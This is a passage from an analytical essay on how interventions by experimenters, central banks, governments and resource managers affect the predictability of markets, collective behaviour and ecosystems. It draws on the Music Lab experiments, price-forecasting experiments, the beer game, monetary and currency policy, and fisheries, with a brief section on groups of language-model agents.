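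In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the worlds with download counts sorted songs by number of downloads, which raised the chance that a participant listened to the currently most popular song from about 20 percent to almost 50 percent. In both experiments, a song's success was less predictable when people could see the counts, and the difference was statistically significant. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that unpredictability was about 50 percent higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the evidence for that increase is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06.

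The songs that were most popular among people who saw no counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts also estimated how much knowing people's tastes would help a music executive predict success. They summed the errors in the predicted market shares of all 48 songs, giving a total between 0 and 2. Predicting the same share for every song gave an error of 0.77 in the second experiment. Using the shares from the group that saw no counts, which is like having extensive market research, reduced it only to 0.65. With about 1,000 downloads per world, sampling noise alone would produce an error of roughly 0.2 if each download were independent, so most of the rest probably comes from people following one another.

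In a simple model of this effect, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new participant picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its variance is 0.083. If the participants tossed coins instead, the variance after 700 choices would be about 0.0004. The final share is unpredictable at the start but becomes much easier to predict once the early choices are public. When the counts stand at 60 and 40, a forecaster can predict a final share of 0.6 with an error variance of only 0.0024. Real participants had their own tastes, so the effect on the website was less extreme.

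Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment on a smaller scale, with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Seeing the counts still made success less predictable, but apparently by less than before. They suspect that the feedback loop was weaker because participants who saw the counts judged more songs for themselves, listening to 7.2 each on average instead of 3.5, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. Knowing participants' tastes also reduced the prediction error more, by 38 percent instead of 16.

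Download counts are useful to each person who sees them. The website did not favour any song or try to change which songs succeeded, so it was not an intervener in the sense used here. The experiments show that giving people useful information can make their collective behaviour harder to predict, even if nobody is trying to direct it.

### Secretly reversing the ranking

Salganik and Watts (2008) intervened in a later experiment with 12,207 participants, described in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let real download counts build up and then reversed them in some of the worlds, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, the second least popular appeared to be second, and so on. Participants did not know about the reversal, and the site kept adding their real downloads to the false counts.

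For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that seemed popular attracted more listeners and downloads, while songs that had lost their high counts attracted fewer. However, the ranking as a whole did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs recovered in the long run. The reversal also weakened the correlation between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced total downloads.

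The weaker correlation makes a song's popularity harder to forecast from its appeal alone. The best linear forecast leaves a share 1 − r² of the variance in popularity unexplained, where r is the correlation. If r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, to use invented numbers, the unexplained share would rise from 36 to 84 percent. A forecaster who knew about the reversal could do better by taking the false counts into account, like the grain merchants who learned the government's rule.

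This intervention was covert but not benign, because participants gained nothing from the false ranking. The effect on forecasters would have been the same if the researchers had raised the counts of songs they thought people would enjoy, since forecasters would still have relied on an outdated relationship. The best songs recovered, which shows that such an intervener has limited power over people who can judge the outcome for themselves.

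### Forecasts that determine the price

Download counts create an amplifying loop because popularity leads to more popularity. Economists have compared amplifying and damping loops in learning-to-forecast experiments, where participants predict a price and their predictions determine it. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, analysed one with 78 participants in 13 groups of six. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describes the procedure. In each of 50 periods, participants predicted the next price and earned more for smaller errors. They could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the equation that turned forecasts into prices.

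In six of the groups, the equation was

price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise

and in the other seven it was

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise

where the noise has variance 0.25. The first equation has negative feedback, as in a market for pigs, where farmers who expect a high price raise more of them and so drive the price down. The second has positive feedback, as in a share market, where buyers who expect a high price bid it up. In both, if everybody predicts 60, the price is 60 apart from the noise.

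Under negative feedback, prices settled near 60, in most groups well before the tenth period. Under positive feedback, participants agreed almost at once, but often on the wrong price. In the example from Hommes's *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (2013), they converged on about 30 within two or three periods, and the price then swung slowly around 60.

If all six participants predict 30, the negative-feedback equation gives a price of about 88.6, and everyone can see that they were badly wrong. The positive-feedback equation gives about 31.4. The participants' forecast was far from 60 but only about 1.4 away from the resulting price, so they have little reason to change it.

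The price was much less stable under positive feedback than under negative feedback, but participants were not much worse at predicting it. Heemeijer and colleagues report that earnings, which depended on accuracy, were close to the maximum in both kinds of market.

Hommes attributes the difference in price behaviour to the forecasting rules that people switch to. In his model, participants choose among four simple rules and favour those that have worked well. Under positive feedback, rules that extrapolate the recent trend forecast well, and the more people use them, the longer the trend lasts. Under negative feedback, these rules forecast badly and people drop them. For example, if everyone expects the last price change to repeat itself under positive feedback, the price swings around 60 in waves of about 29 periods, which fade slowly unless new noise keeps them going. Under negative feedback,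 the price's distance from 60 would soon more than double every period, so nobody would use the rule for long.

These swings make longer-range forecasts less accurate. The table below extends the illustration to a forecaster who knows the equation and how participants make their predictions. The last row is for a hypothetical case in which someone has weakened the feedback from 20/21 to 1/2.

| Participants' forecasts under positive feedback | Volatility | Error variance, one period ahead | Ten periods ahead |
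|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone predicts 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everyone extrapolates the last change | 55.8 | 0.25 | 25.6 |
| Everyone extrapolates, with weaker feedback | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Individual mistakes also had different effects in the negative-feedback and positive-feedback markets. Each participant's forecast made up one sixth of the average, so a forecast 50 points too high moved the price by about 8 points. Heemeijer and colleagues saw occasional outliers of this kind in both types of market. These outliers never destabilised the price under negative feedback, but they made the swings larger in some positive-feedback groups. An intervener with a large share of a market could also make price swings larger by accident.

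### Interest-rate rules that steady expectations

A central bank can try to weaken an amplifying loop, as in the last row of the table. When people expect higher inflation, firms raise their prices, and borrowing looks cheaper because people expect to repay in money that is worth less. Both effects push inflation up. If the bank raises its interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, which pushes inflation back down. Economists call this policy the Taylor principle.

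Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues (2021), in *Managing self-organization of expectations through monetary policy*, tested the Taylor principle in a laboratory economy where participants' forecasts influenced inflation. Inflation converged to the central bank's target only if the bank followed the principle, but following it did not guarantee convergence. Their 2014 working paper of the same title lists four experimental results: convergence, runaway inflation or deflation, lasting oscillations, and oscillations that died out. The 2021 paper attributes the bank's control over inflation to its effect on the feedback between expectations and outcomes.

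In the price equation above, whether the price settles depends on how people forecast it. With positive feedback of 20/21, the price returns to 60 if everyone expects the last price to continue, but its swings grow by about 7 percent each period if everyone expects the next change to be 1.2 times the last one. Reducing the feedback to 1/2 makes these swings die out. A bank therefore has to respond strongly enough to counter the forecasting rules people actually use, which may require a stronger response than the theory's minimum.

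These results count against any general claim that intervention makes a system harder to predict. An economy in which inflation stays near a known target is easier to forecast, especially several periods ahead, than one in which inflation might spiral up or down. The experiments do not report whether outsiders' forecast errors became less variable, but convergence should help outsiders at longer horizons. However, a fixed rule sets the interest rate in these experiments, so the bank adds no policy noise. The results support active policy that follows a steady rule, as one would expect from Lucas's and Okun's arguments.

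### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, the players' own corrections cause the trouble. Teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used the game for decades when John Sterman analysed the results in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they receive orders from the next player down the chain, ship what they can, and decide how much to order or brew. Deliveries take several weeks. Every case in stock costs money, every unfilled order costs more, and the team tries to minimise its total cost.

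Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This increase was the only disturbance, yet it caused large swings in orders and stock, and the swings were larger closer to the factory. Teams' costs averaged about ten times the lowest possible.

Sterman found that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. In a simplified example, suppose a shop wants 12 cases in stock and each order takes three weeks to arrive. Customers start buying eight cases a week instead of four. The owner orders eight plus half of any shortfall in stock, forgetting about earlier orders that are still on the way.

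| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock after sales | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| Order | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |

An owner who counted the beer on its way would order 20 cases in the first week and eight in every later week, and stock would return to 12 in week four and stay there. The forgetful owner keeps ordering extra when enough beer is already coming, then cuts back. The supplier sees weekly orders rise to 14 cases and fall to four, although customers buy eight every week. If the supplier makes the same mistake, the factory sees even larger swings.

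Players usually blamed the customers. When researchers asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew demand that rose and fell. They had created the swings themselves but treated them as outside events they had to forecast. Like the three governments in the grain market, the players shared a goal and failed because of a false belief, though theirs was about a delay.

The beer game measured costs and orders, not the variance of anyone's forecast errors. A simple ordering rule explained most of the variation in Sterman's data, so an observer who knew the rule could have predicted much of what the players did. The game is therefore good evidence that well-meaning people can make a system more volatile without noticing. It shows that the system became less predictable only for the players, who did not understand what caused the swings.

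### Groups of language-model agents

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), five AI agents based on language models shared a resource such as a lake of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch and discussed the results, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit. The agents' goal was to make the fish last, but with most models they caught too many and the stock collapsed. The best model kept the resource going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents did considerably better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The study measured survival, catches and equality, but not predictability.

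Another experiment is more informative about prediction. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them when both chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the whole population settled on one name. Across repeated runs, some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference.

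A forecaster who had tested the agents one at a time would therefore have expected every name to be equally likely to win. But interaction favoured particular names, which made the group more predictable to anyone who had watched earlier runs. In the music experiments, people's interactions instead made the result harder to predict from individual tastes.

The same study added a committed minority of agents who always chose a different name. This minority acted as an intervener, and once it was large enough, it could overturn the established convention. The size required depended on the model. Someone who knew only the established convention would have expected it to continue, but knowing about the minority and the threshold would have made the change predictable.

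Both studies used models much weaker than those available in 2026, and newer models might manage a lake better or settle on names differently. But the design of the music experiments would work well with AI agents. A researcher could restart an identical population many times, add an intervener to half of the runs, and tell only some forecasters what rule the intervener follows. This would directly test whether well-meant interventions by a powerful agent can make a system harder to predict, at least for the agents involved.

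### Missing from the laboratory

In all of these experiments, the interveners were simple. A fixed interest-rate rule does not adapt to the people trying to predict it, and the false song counts did not change in response to listeners' behavior. None of the experiments included an actor who could foresee participants' reactions much better than the participants could themselves. Such an actor might correct its mistakes before anyone noticed them, or might exploit forecasters in ways that no fixed rule could.

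Participants also had little chance to adapt. Music Lab allowed each person to take part only once, so nobody could learn from experience that the counts were misleading. The price forecasters had 50 periods, but they could not hire analysts or choose to study a central bank instead of the market, as investors do in Brunnermeier and colleagues' model. Experienced professional forecasters might make smaller errors. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and the media add to it, in which case their experiments would understate the problem.

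An experiment in which six people predict one price cannot show what happens when a single actor intervenes in many connected markets at once. Central banks and governments have intervened on that scale for decades, and forecasters have recorded their predictions.

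## Observation: central banks, governments and markets

Central banks and governments usually intervene because something has already gone wrong. An oil shock or a collapsing currency makes forecasting harder whether or not anyone responds, so if forecasts get worse after an intervention, the cause may be the intervention or the shock that prompted it.

### The Phillips curve in the 1970s

In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. American prices followed a similar pattern in the 1960s. Between 1961 and 1969, unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 percent while inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 percent. A forecaster who extended that pattern would have expected very low inflation if unemployment rose above 7 percent. But in 1975, unemployment averaged 8.5 percent and inflation 9.1 percent.

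Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the Phillips curve would shift once people came to expect inflation. Their warning came before the relation broke down, which counts in its favour. But oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, food prices rose sharply, and the American government lifted its price controls. These shocks could have raised inflation and unemployment together even if no policymaker had tried to exploit the Phillips curve. The episode therefore shows that the old relation failed, but it doesn't show how much policy contributed to the failure.

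A revised Phillips curve did much better. Stock and Watson tested a version that predicts the change in inflation instead of its level, so that recent inflation stands in for what people expect. Over 1970–1983, adding unemployment to such a model reduced the mean squared error of its two-year-ahead forecasts by 39 percent. Unemployment was still a useful predictor in the decade when the original curve stopped working, at least for a forecaster who allowed for changing expectations. Forecasters at the time had a harder task because they first had to discover which version to use.

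### Money targets and Goodhart's law

Several central banks also tried to use the quantity of money to guide policy. The Bank of England's equations relating the public's demand for money to incomes and interest rates had fitted data from the 1960s well. In 1971, the British authorities replaced direct limits on bank lending with a system that relied more on interest rates. Broad money, which includes bank deposits as well as cash, grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, much faster than the equations implied.

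In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. It overlaps with the Lucas critique, but a regularity can also collapse without any change in people's expectations, because they find substitutes for whatever the authorities control.

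Suppose people hold 80 units of bank deposits and 20 units of similar assets elsewhere, and their spending depends on the total. A forecaster can then estimate the total by multiplying deposits by 1.25. If people want 10 percent more of these assets but the government limits deposit growth to 5 percent, deposits rise to 84 and the other assets to 26. The forecaster predicts a total of 105, but the actual total is 110, so the government has restrained deposits more than spending.

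During parts of the 1970s, the British authorities penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme nicknamed the corset. To avoid the penalties, banks arranged for companies to borrow from other investors through bills that the banks guaranteed, and this lending did not show up in deposits. After the authorities abolished the corset in 1980, much of the business returned to the banks and measured money jumped. Money growth overshot the government's target range of 7 to 11 percent by a wide margin, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected higher inflation. Inflation instead fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983.

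Deregulation and financial innovation also weakened these relations. In the United States, the economist Stephen Goldfeld found that from 1974, a year before the Federal Reserve began to publish money targets, the standard equation predicted much more money than people held. High interest rates had already given people a reason to move money out of accounts that paid no interest. In Germany, the central bank published money targets from 1975 until the euro arrived, yet many studies found that money demand stayed fairly stable for most of that time. Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency, which is strongest when people have good substitutes for whatever the authorities control.

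### Calmer inflation and less useful models

After the early 1980s, American inflation became less volatile and forecast errors shrank, but including unemployment no longer improved Stock and Watson's inflation forecasts. It raised the mean squared error of their two-year-ahead forecasts by 78 percent. A naive forecast that inflation over the next year would equal its average over the past year had a mean squared error 21 percent higher than the Phillips curve model's in 1970–1983, but 40 percent lower in 1984–2004.

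Stock and Watson split inflation into a slowly moving trend and temporary fluctuations, estimated the error variance of one-year-ahead forecasts, and traced the fall in errors to one source.

| Source of forecast error | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| New shocks to the trend | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Misjudging the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Temporary shocks | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.99 | 0.35 |

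Nearly all the improvement came from a steadier trend, which also made the current trend easier to estimate. A central bank that keeps inflation near a fixed level would have this effect. Stock and Watson call monetary policy the obvious explanation, but do not test it against alternatives such as smaller shocks or changes in the structure of the economy.

The size of the loss in predictive power may depend partly on the benchmark used. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* replaces the usual benchmark with a model in which inflation also depends on its own future values, as it might if people look ahead. With this model, it finds little change in forecast accuracy between the periods.

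### How good policy can flatten the Phillips curve

*Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro, 2019) explains a version of Friedman's thermostat, in which strong demand still tends to raise inflation but this tendency can disappear from the data. A central bank that wants steady inflation offsets changes in demand before they affect prices. When a shock such as a rise in the cost of oil pushes up prices directly, the bank slows the economy to limit inflation. High inflation then coincides with low output, which hides the effect of demand.

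A small example with invented numbers reproduces the pattern that Stock and Watson found. Let inflation, measured from its target, be

inflation = 0.5 × output gap + u

where u is a price shock with variance 1. At first the bank does not respond, and changes in demand give the output gap a variance of 4. Later the bank offsets most changes in demand, leaving an error e with variance 1, and lowers output by one unit for each unit of u. The output gap is now e − u, so inflation is 0.5 × (e + u). If e and u are independent, the correlation between inflation and the output gap is exactly zero, even though the first equation still holds.

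| How the forecaster predicts inflation | Error variance before the bank responds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the target | 2 | 0.5 |
| Uses the output gap and the old relation | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the output gap and a relation estimated from new data | 1 | 0.5 |

Policy cuts the naive forecast's error variance to a quarter, and nobody's forecasts get worse. The Phillips curve model's error variance goes from half that of the naive forecast to twice as much. The bank has removed the variation that the model once explained, but a forecaster could easily conclude that inflation had become harder to predict. Unlike the grain merchants, these forecasters lose only their advantage over people who know less.

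McLeay and Tenreyro tested the idea by comparing American metropolitan areas, because the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country and cannot offset a boom in a single city. They found a steeper Phillips curve across cities than in national data, as their explanation predicts. Hazell, Herreño, Nakamura and Steinsson (2022) made a similar comparison across states, but found that the curve was already fairly flat in the early 1980s and that inflation fell then mainly because people came to expect less of it. Both studies give policy a large role in calming inflation, but they disagree about whether it hid a strong relation between unemployment and inflation or lowered expectations of inflation when that relation was already weak.

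### Forecasts after 2021

In December 2020, the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected inflation of 1.8 percent in 2021, but it exceeded 5 percent. A year later, the median forecast for 2022 was 2.6 percent, and inflation again exceeded 5 percent. In early 2021, the Bank of England expected British inflation to be close to 2 percent two years later, but it reached 11.1 percent in October 2022.

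These misses ended the run of small errors, but they are weak evidence that intervention made inflation harder to predict. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the initial American surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages. Large government spending and low interest rates added to demand, but governments had announced both. Forecasters knew about these policies but misjudged their effects, the kind of uncertainty William Brainard analysed. They also failed to foresee the rises in energy and food prices or the shortages.

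The Federal Reserve was no better at forecasting its own actions. In December 2021, its median policymaker expected an interest rate of 0.9 percent at the end of 2022, but the actual rate was about 4.4 percent. Much of this difference was a response to unexpectedly high inflation rather than random variation in policy. Someone who knew the Federal Reserve's rule for setting rates perfectly would still have mispredicted the rate because they would not have foreseen the inflation. An intervener that publishes its plans can remove forecasters' uncertainty about what it intends to do, but not about events that it cannot predict either.

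Longer-term expectations were much more stable. American inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, but professional forecasters' average expectation for the next ten years stayed below 3 percent.

### Announced targets

Inflation targeting, which New Zealand introduced in 1990 and many other countries later adopted, was meant to create steady expectations of this kind. The central bank announces its target inflation rate and explains how it intends to reach it. If people believe the bank, the target helps them predict inflation, just as knowing a thermostat's setting helps a visitor predict the temperature of a house.

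Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) used bond prices to estimate what investors expected inflation to be many years ahead. In Britain, these expectations moved with economic news until 1997, when the government gave the Bank of England control over interest rates. They largely stopped doing so afterwards. American investors' expectations moved with the news during the period studied, when the United States had no official inflation target. The British change is unusually informative because a new government announced it within days of an election, so no economic crisis had prompted it. Britain already had an inflation target before the change, which suggests that a target steadies expectations only if people trust the institution behind it.

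Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan (2005) compared seven countries that adopted inflation targets with 13 that did not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there. Unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway, and once Ball and Sheridan allowed for this, they found no clear benefit from targeting.

Openness about interest rates also helped forecasters. Until 1994, the Federal Reserve did not announce its rate decisions when it made them, and traders had to infer them from its operations in the money market. Swanson (2006) found that private forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate had become more accurate since the late 1980s, and that forecasters disagreed less. Forecasts of output and inflation did not improve in the same way. A calmer economy should have improved all of these forecasts,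 so the difference suggests that greater openness made interest rates easier to predict. This finding is the closest in the research on monetary policy to a direct measurement of policy noise, because it compares forecasts of the intervener's actions with forecasts of output and inflation over the same years.

### Promises about future interest rates

After the 2008 financial crisis, many central banks that had cut interest rates almost to zero began to say how long they expected to keep them there. Economists call this forward guidance. In August 2011, the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its rate exceptionally low at least through mid-2013.

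Philippe Andrade, Gaetano Gaballo, Eric Mengus and Benoît Mojon (2019) found that professional forecasters then agreed closely about future interest rates but interpreted the announcement in two ways. Some took it as a sign that the economy was weaker than they had thought, and others as a promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovered, which would raise spending and inflation. An announcement can therefore make the intervener's actions easier to predict while leaving people unsure about their effects.

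Some forms of guidance may have increased uncertainty. Ehrmann, Gaballo, Hoffmann and Strasser (2019) compared guidance across countries and found that it usually made bond yields react less to economic news, but that yields reacted more when a central bank gave a date in the near future. In their model, a somewhat more precise public statement makes market prices less informative, so investors who learn from those prices can become more uncertain, but a sufficiently precise statement always reduces uncertainty. The mechanism resembles Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong's model, in which attention to the government reduces the private information in prices.

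Guidance can also mislead people when it turns out wrong. In 2021, Australia's central bank said it did not expect to raise interest rates until 2024 at the earliest. It raised them in May 2022, after inflation rose much faster than the bank had forecast. The statement was conditional on the economy, but many borrowers treated it as a promise. They would have forecast their mortgage costs better if the bank had published only the conditions under which it would raise rates.

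### Secret and reported currency intervention

Currency markets allow a more direct comparison between secret and announced interventions. Central banks buy or sell foreign currency to influence the exchange rate, and they can tell traders about an operation within minutes or keep it secret. Dominguez (1998), in *Central bank intervention and exchange rate volatility*, studied American, German and Japanese interventions between 1977 and 1994. She obtained daily records from the American and German central banks and called an operation secret if no newspaper or news agency had reported it, though some traders may still have known about it.

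Dominguez's measure of volatility is close to forecast error variance. Daily changes in exchange rates are almost impossible to predict, so the variance of a day's change, given what happened before, is roughly the error variance of the best forecast from past prices. She estimated it with a model that sets each day's variance equal to the sum of a constant, a fraction of the previous day's variance, a fraction of the previous day's squared surprise, and terms for interventions. The variance was normally about 0.5, and the table gives her estimates of how much it changed on a day with an intervention.

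| Period | Secret days | Reported American, dollar–mark | Secret, dollar–mark | Reported American, dollar–yen | Secret, dollar–yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | 11 | −0.168 | +0.251 | −0.061 | +0.267 |
| 1987–94 | 105 | +0.060 | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.030 |
| 1977–94 | 1,367 | +0.015 | +0.012 | +0.004 | +0.003 |

Secret interventions raised the variance in every period. Dominguez takes this as evidence that ambiguous signals increase volatility. But the large estimates come from only 11 days. Over the whole period, secret interventions had a tiny effect, and reported American interventions raised the variance by slightly more. The evidence better supports a small increase in volatility from secret interventions than a large advantage from announcing them.

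The effects of reported interventions also matched governments' aims poorly. In 1985, governments wanted to push the dollar down, and their reported operations made exchange rates less volatile. From 1987 they wanted stable exchange rates, but reported American operations made the dollar–mark rate more volatile. Dominguez suggests that mixed signals may be one reason. By 1989, some Federal Reserve officials were uneasy about selling dollars while their interest-rate policy was supporting the currency. Traders who saw the intervention might still not know which policy would last.

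### Separating intervention from turmoil

Authorities often intervene because a market is turbulent, which can make a helpful intervention look harmful. Suppose the variance is 0.4 on four days out of five and 1.0 on the rest, which are turbulent. A central bank intervenes on half of the turbulent days and lowers the variance on those days to 0.8. The average variance on all other days is 0.47, so the intervention appears to have raised the variance by 0.33, when it lowered it by 0.2.

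Dominguez checked whether unusual exchange rates or high volatility over the previous days predicted interventions, and found no evidence that they did. This makes it less likely that earlier turmoil explains her results. However, her test would not detect a bank intervening in the afternoon in response to turmoil that morning. She also cites work by Geert Almekinders and Sylvester Eijffinger, who found that rising volatility led central banks to intervene more heavily during several short periods between 1987 and 1989.

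One way to reduce this problem is to use intraday data. In a later study of interventions since 1989, Dominguez found that they affected volatility within hours and on the day itself, but found little evidence of longer-lasting increases. Another way is to look for a change in intervention that current market conditions did not cause. Jonathan Kearns and Roberto Rigobon (2005) used decisions by the Australian and Japanese central banks to stop making small interventions. They found that buying 100 million US dollars' worth of Australian dollars raised the currency by 1.3 to 1.8 percent, assuming that the change of practice did not coincide with a change in how the market worked.

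Colombia's central bank sold currency options whenever the exchange rate moved a preset distance from its recent average, which created conditions close to an experiment. Guido Kuersteiner, David Phillips and Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas (2018) compared days when the rate was just past this threshold with days when it was just short of it, since market conditions were almost the same. The interventions moved the exchange rate, but the effect faded within two to three weeks. This design separates the effect of intervention from that of market turmoil better than the other designs do, but it provides little evidence about secrecy because everyone knew the rule.

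The broadest study isolates the effect of intervention less convincingly. In *When is foreign exchange intervention effective?*, Fratzscher, Gloede and colleagues (2018) collected daily data for 1995–2011 from 33 central banks, most of which had never published theirs. The banks intervened on 19 percent of trading days, and on about 34 percent where they kept the exchange rate within a narrow band. Interventions dampened an earlier movement in the exchange rate in about 80 percent of cases. Where currencies floated more freely, interventions moved the rate in the intended direction about 60 percent of the time. They were more likely to do so if they were large, followed the existing trend, or came with public statements.

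The first figure needs to be compared with what would have happened without intervention. If successive movements are independent and follow a bell curve, a rise one standard deviation above average has an 84 percent chance of being followed by a smaller rise or a fall. A bank that intervened after such rises would seem to succeed most of the time even if it had no effect. But banks usually act against strong trends, so an intervention that fails to reverse the currency's movement may still have had an effect. Fratzscher and colleagues recognise this second problem and describe their estimates as reduced form, meaning that the estimates do not fully separate causes. Their finding on public statements suggests that openness makes intervention more effective, but it does not show whether openness makes exchange rates easier to forecast.

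### Japan's interventions in 2026

On 23 July 2026, the yen fell to almost 164 per dollar, its weakest level in about 40 years. According to Xinhua's *Japan's record single-day yen intervention revealed in official Q3 data* (2026), Japan bought a record 7.98 trillion yen on 30 July, intervened jointly with the United States on 31 July, and intervened again on 3 August. Its purchases over the three days totalled 15.4 trillion yen, or about 96 billion dollars.

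Outsiders learned the details slowly. The two governments confirmed their joint operation on 3 August, but Japan published the total only at the end of August and the daily amounts in November. *Japan spends record $96B to stem yen's decline* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that market estimates of the total had ranged from 68.9 to 75.2 billion dollars, which was around a quarter too low. *Japan spent record US$96.5 billion to support yen over past month* (The Business Times) cited central bank data suggesting that Japan had spent up to 9.6 trillion yen on 30 July alone, which was too high. Until November, traders also believed that Japan had intervened on two days, when it had intervened on three.

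Earlier interventions had typically followed central bank decisions or important economic data, but this one began the day before a decision. The Business Times' *Japan says three-day intervention lifted yen in summer* suggests that officials were trying out ways to surprise traders. If so, they deliberately made their policy harder to predict, because speculators can profit from an intervention they see coming.

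The yen strengthened from about 163 per dollar before the intervention to 155.20 by 3 August, a move of nearly 5 percent. A typical movement over three days would be about 1.2 percent, based on the average daily variance that Dominguez reports for the dollar–yen rate. Anyone forecasting the exchange rate for the following week therefore faced an unusually large error, even though the intervention was meant to counter disorderly movements. The effect on longer forecasts is less clear. The yen weakened to around 159.50, strengthened to the 152 range in early September, and was back at about 158 in November.

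The episode shows that forecasters can misjudge for months how large a covert intervention was and on how many days it took place, even when they know that it happened. It does not show what the yen would have done without the intervention, because South Korea bought its own currency at the same time, investors were weighing a possible rise in Japanese interest rates, and the United States publicly promised support.

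### China's share purchases in 2015

Between July 2014 and June 2015, the Chinese stock market rose by more than 150 percent, partly because inexperienced investors bought shares with borrowed money. It then fell by over 30 percent. Lenders demanded repayment, forcing investors to sell, which pushed prices down further. From June to September, a group of state-organised investment firms known as the national team bought shares to stop the fall. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that the team invested in 1,365 companies, about half of those listed, and that its purchases amounted to 6 percent of the market's total value.

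Studies they cite found that the purchases raised the value of the rescued companies, made their shares easier to trade and reduced their risk of default. It is harder to establish whether share prices also became a worse guide to companies' prospects. A researcher could compare how well prices predicted later profits at companies whose shares the national team bought and at companies whose shares it did not buy. But officials chose which shares to buy, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Investors may also have expected the government to rescue the remaining companies, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

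At the same time, the government cut interest rates, relaxed rules on borrowing to buy shares and, from 8 July, barred anyone who owned at least 5 percent of a company from selling. Large owners often know more than other investors about their company, and the ban kept any bad news they had from affecting the price through their sales. Prices could therefore have become less informative even if the national team had bought nothing.

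## Observation: managed forests, rivers and fisheries

Lakes and forests, like the furnaces of control theory, do not anticipate what their managers will do, but many of them, unlike furnaces, can shift abruptly from one lasting state to another. The people who fish, farm and build around them do anticipate the manager's actions, and in some cases they cause much of the trouble.

### Holling and Meffe on removing natural variation

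Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, argue that an ecosystem becomes less resilient when managers narrow its natural range of variation. It then copes less well with outside shocks, which leads to "crises and surprises". Resilience here means how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, contrasts this with the engineer's meaning, which is how quickly a system returns to its target. Management can speed up that return while reducing the size of the disturbance the system can absorb.

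One of Holling's examples is the grassland of eastern and southern Africa, where wild herds used to graze in short, intense bursts. Between bursts, productive but drought-sensitive grasses spread. Each burst gave the advantage back to deep-rooted grasses that survive droughts. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing, and the productive grasses took over. The land yielded more, but a drought it would once have survived could now turn it into shrubland, often irreversibly.

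In another of his examples, hatcheries on the west coast of North America quickly made salmon catches larger and more predictable. Fishermen responded by investing more and fishing harder, which drove many of the less productive wild stocks to local extinction. The industry then depended on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity began to decline. The predictable catches contributed to the later problem because people invested as though those catches would last.

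Early success can also leave managers knowing less. Holling and Meffe describe agencies that cut research and monitoring to concentrate on efficient control, while society came to depend on that control. But Holling writes that by the 1980s he had come to see such declines as temporary, since agencies sometimes learned from them and changed course.

A fishery with invented numbers shows what these accounts imply for forecast errors, which they do not measure. Suppose the yearly catch averages 100 with a variance of 400, each year is independent of the last, and the stock never collapses. A manager then reduces the variance to 100 but creates a 2 percent chance each year of a lasting collapse, after which the catch averages 20. The table gives the error variance for a forecaster who knows all this and predicts from a year when the stock is healthy.

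| Years ahead | Without the manager | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 225 |
| 2 | 400 | 343 |
| 3 | 400 | 454 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,057 |

The manager has made the catch easier to predict one or two years ahead but harder from the third year on. If the fishery collapses, the catch becomes easy to predict, and the error variance falls back to 100 at every horizon.

### A lake, a fishery and a rangeland

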